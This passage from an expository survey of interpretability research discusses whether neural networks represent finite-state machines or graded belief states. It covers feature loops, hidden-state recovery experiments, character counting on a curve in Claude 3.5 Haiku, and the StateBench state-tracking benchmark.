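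The networks' accuracy fell sharply on sequences modestly longer than those in training, although Zhang and colleagues call the state machine robust. Networks trained on up to 20 inputs were about 99% accurate on 20 inputs, 87% on 22, 24% on 24, and 0% on 30. The machine's update rule is the same at every length, so these networks had learned something more fragile than that rule. They may have lost track of which input to apply the rule to.

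Features can also form a loop through the text a model generates, even if nobody trained the model to be a state machine. Adriaensen and Maene cite an example that Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model of ordinary text with 512 neurons. One feature responds to words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, while another responds to underscores and makes capitals more likely. As the model generates text, the two features alternate and produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Another loop, with four features, generates simple HTML, the code behind web pages.

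No connection inside the network leads from the underscore feature back to the capitals feature, so these loops are not circuits in the usual sense. The model learned each half separately, by predicting text in which capitals and underscores alternate. The number of states can change with dictionary size, because features split in a larger dictionary and make the two-state loop more complicated.

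### Recovering four hidden states

In most of these experiments, each symbol determines the next state exactly, but a reader of ordinary language often has to infer what is going on from ambiguous clues. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether a state machine can be recovered from a network that faces this kind of ambiguity.

The data came from processes that moved at random among four hidden states with fixed probabilities. From state 1, for example, a process had a 70% chance of staying there, a 20% chance of moving to state 2 and a 10% chance of moving to state 3. In each state it produced one of six symbols, and the network received only the symbols. In the easy version, state 1 produced its most common symbol 78% of the time, so the state was fairly easy to recognize. In the hard version this fell to 24%, and the other states produced much the same mixture of symbols.

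X trained five small transformers on each of three versions, and all of them predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. He sorted their activations into four groups by similarity, matched the groups to the hidden states, and counted how often the activations moved from one group to another. The table shows the KL divergence between these transition rates and the true ones (lower is better). "Shuffled" means he put the recovered states in random order.

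| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the trained network did well, but a network with random weights (second column) did practically as well, presumably because its activations still reflect the recent symbols, which are good clues to the state. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version, where the trained network did better in all five pairs. In the hard version, there was nothing to recover.

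X also tested whether the groups affect the network's predictions. In "state forcing", he replaced the activation at one position with the average activation of a group, then compared the network's prediction with the true symbol probabilities for the matching state.

| Version | No change | Average of the right group | Average of a wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
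| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, using the right group moved the prediction much closer to the target, while using a wrong group did not. This suggests that the groups affect the prediction and aren't only a visible pattern in the activations. In the hard version, the choice of group hardly mattered. Even the easy and medium results don't show that the states are discrete. If the groups were regions of one continuous range, moving an activation to the middle of a region would change the prediction in the same way.

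These networks had two layers and read 40 symbols at a time. X gave the grouping method the correct number of states and used the true states to label the groups, neither of which would be possible with a language model. He concludes that the results do not support any claim about state machines in large models.

### Beliefs instead of states

In the hard version, the networks predicted almost perfectly even though nobody could recover the four states from them. An ideal observer who knew all the probabilities could identify the hidden state only 38% of the time in the hard version and 56% in the easy one. The best possible predictor should therefore keep a probability for each of the four states instead of picking one. Together, these probabilities are called a belief state.

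A small example shows why beliefs don't form a short list. Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. A produces the symbol 1 80% of the time, B produces it 20% of the time, and after each symbol the process switches state with a probability of 10%. If the first symbol is 1, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Allowing for a possible switch, it then falls to

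0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the next symbol is also 1, the probability rises to about 0.92, then falls to about 0.84 after accounting for a possible switch. Other sequences of symbols lead to other values, so someone predicting the process can have an unlimited number of beliefs about it, even though it has just two states.

With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the center represents complete uncertainty. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a transformer on a process whose possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. They then looked for a two-dimensional projection of the network's activations that would match these beliefs, and the projection they found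 closely reproduced the fractal.

This is good evidence that a transformer can represent graded beliefs, but *Markovian Circuit Tracing* gives some reason for caution. It also recovered the correct beliefs from trained networks, quite accurately in the easy version, but it recovered them about as well from untrained networks and at least as well from a plain record of the last four symbols. The beliefs may therefore be easy to read because they are a simple function of recent input, rather than because the network has learned to compute them. The processes it tested were different from the one with the fractal, so this doesn't refute the earlier result. Shai and colleagues also found that the beliefs in the residual stream were associated with lower loss, which suggests that training contributed to them.

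Graded states would be a problem for a network that relies on rounding to keep its packed circuits accurate, because rounding a belief of 0.74 to 0 or 1 would lose the information that makes it useful.

Discrete concepts can have continuous representations. Engels and colleagues have reported circular features for the days of the week, and the number helix is also built partly from circles. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, a model could add three days to Friday by rotating three sevenths of the way round, to Monday. The rotation could be by any angle, and a small error would give a point between two days. Someone who looked only at the seven points might still describe this as a machine with seven states.

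### Counting characters on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. If the limit is 80 characters, the line already has 74, and the next word would add eight, the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break.

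A finite-state machine could count the characters in a line with one state for each possible count. Claude instead represents the count as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions of its activations. Attention heads "twist" this curve to estimate how much room remains on the line. Later, the model arranges its estimates so that a linear boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't. The researchers confirmed this account with interventions. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, and they compare these to visual illusions.

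This example shows how a continuous mechanism can look discrete in both its output and its features. The model either breaks the line or doesn't. The sparse features that researchers use to describe the activations also divide the curve into pieces, like cells in an animal's brain that respond to particular places. One feature might cover counts around 40 and another counts around 50. Someone who saw only the list of features could mistake them for the states of a counter, but each covers a stretch of the same curve.

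### How well current models keep track

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, which tests how well a model tracks states, however it represents them. The model reads a long list of changes to several variables and has to work out their final values. The test has four levels of difficulty.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| A variable gets a value once and keeps it | x is always 4 |
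| A new value replaces the old one | x is 4, and later x is 2 |
| The new value depends on the old one | add 5 to x |
| Variables exchange values | swap x and y |

The researchers tested four commercial models from September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder ones, they got worse as the lists grew and fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

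Success on the easier levels is weak evidence of a state machine. If each new value replaces the old one, a model can answer by finding the last line that assigns a value to x, without tracking earlier values. A single attention head can do something close to that. This shortcut doesn't work for additions and swaps, because an early change can affect the final answer.

To compare architectures, the researchers also trained models with 275 million parameters on these problems alone, using lists of eight to 256 changes. Transformers did not fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths. They did well at those lengths on the easier levels, but some got worse as soon as the lists were longer, and others at about ten times the training length. Li and Cotterell found better performance for the simplest kind of machine, though the lists here had up to 64,000 changes. Recurrent models, which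 pass a state from each token to the next, remained perfect on the first three levels at every length. They also learned the swaps at the training lengths, but not at every length.

Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters and only general training, scored about 90% when new values replaced old ones but did no better than chance on swaps, even in short lists.

The wording of a problem also made a large difference. Small models solved nearly all the easiest problems in one format, but scored close to chance when the same problems described cells in a spreadsheet. A model with one general circuit for tracking variables should be able to use it in both cases, unless it can't convert the spreadsheet into a form the circuit can process.
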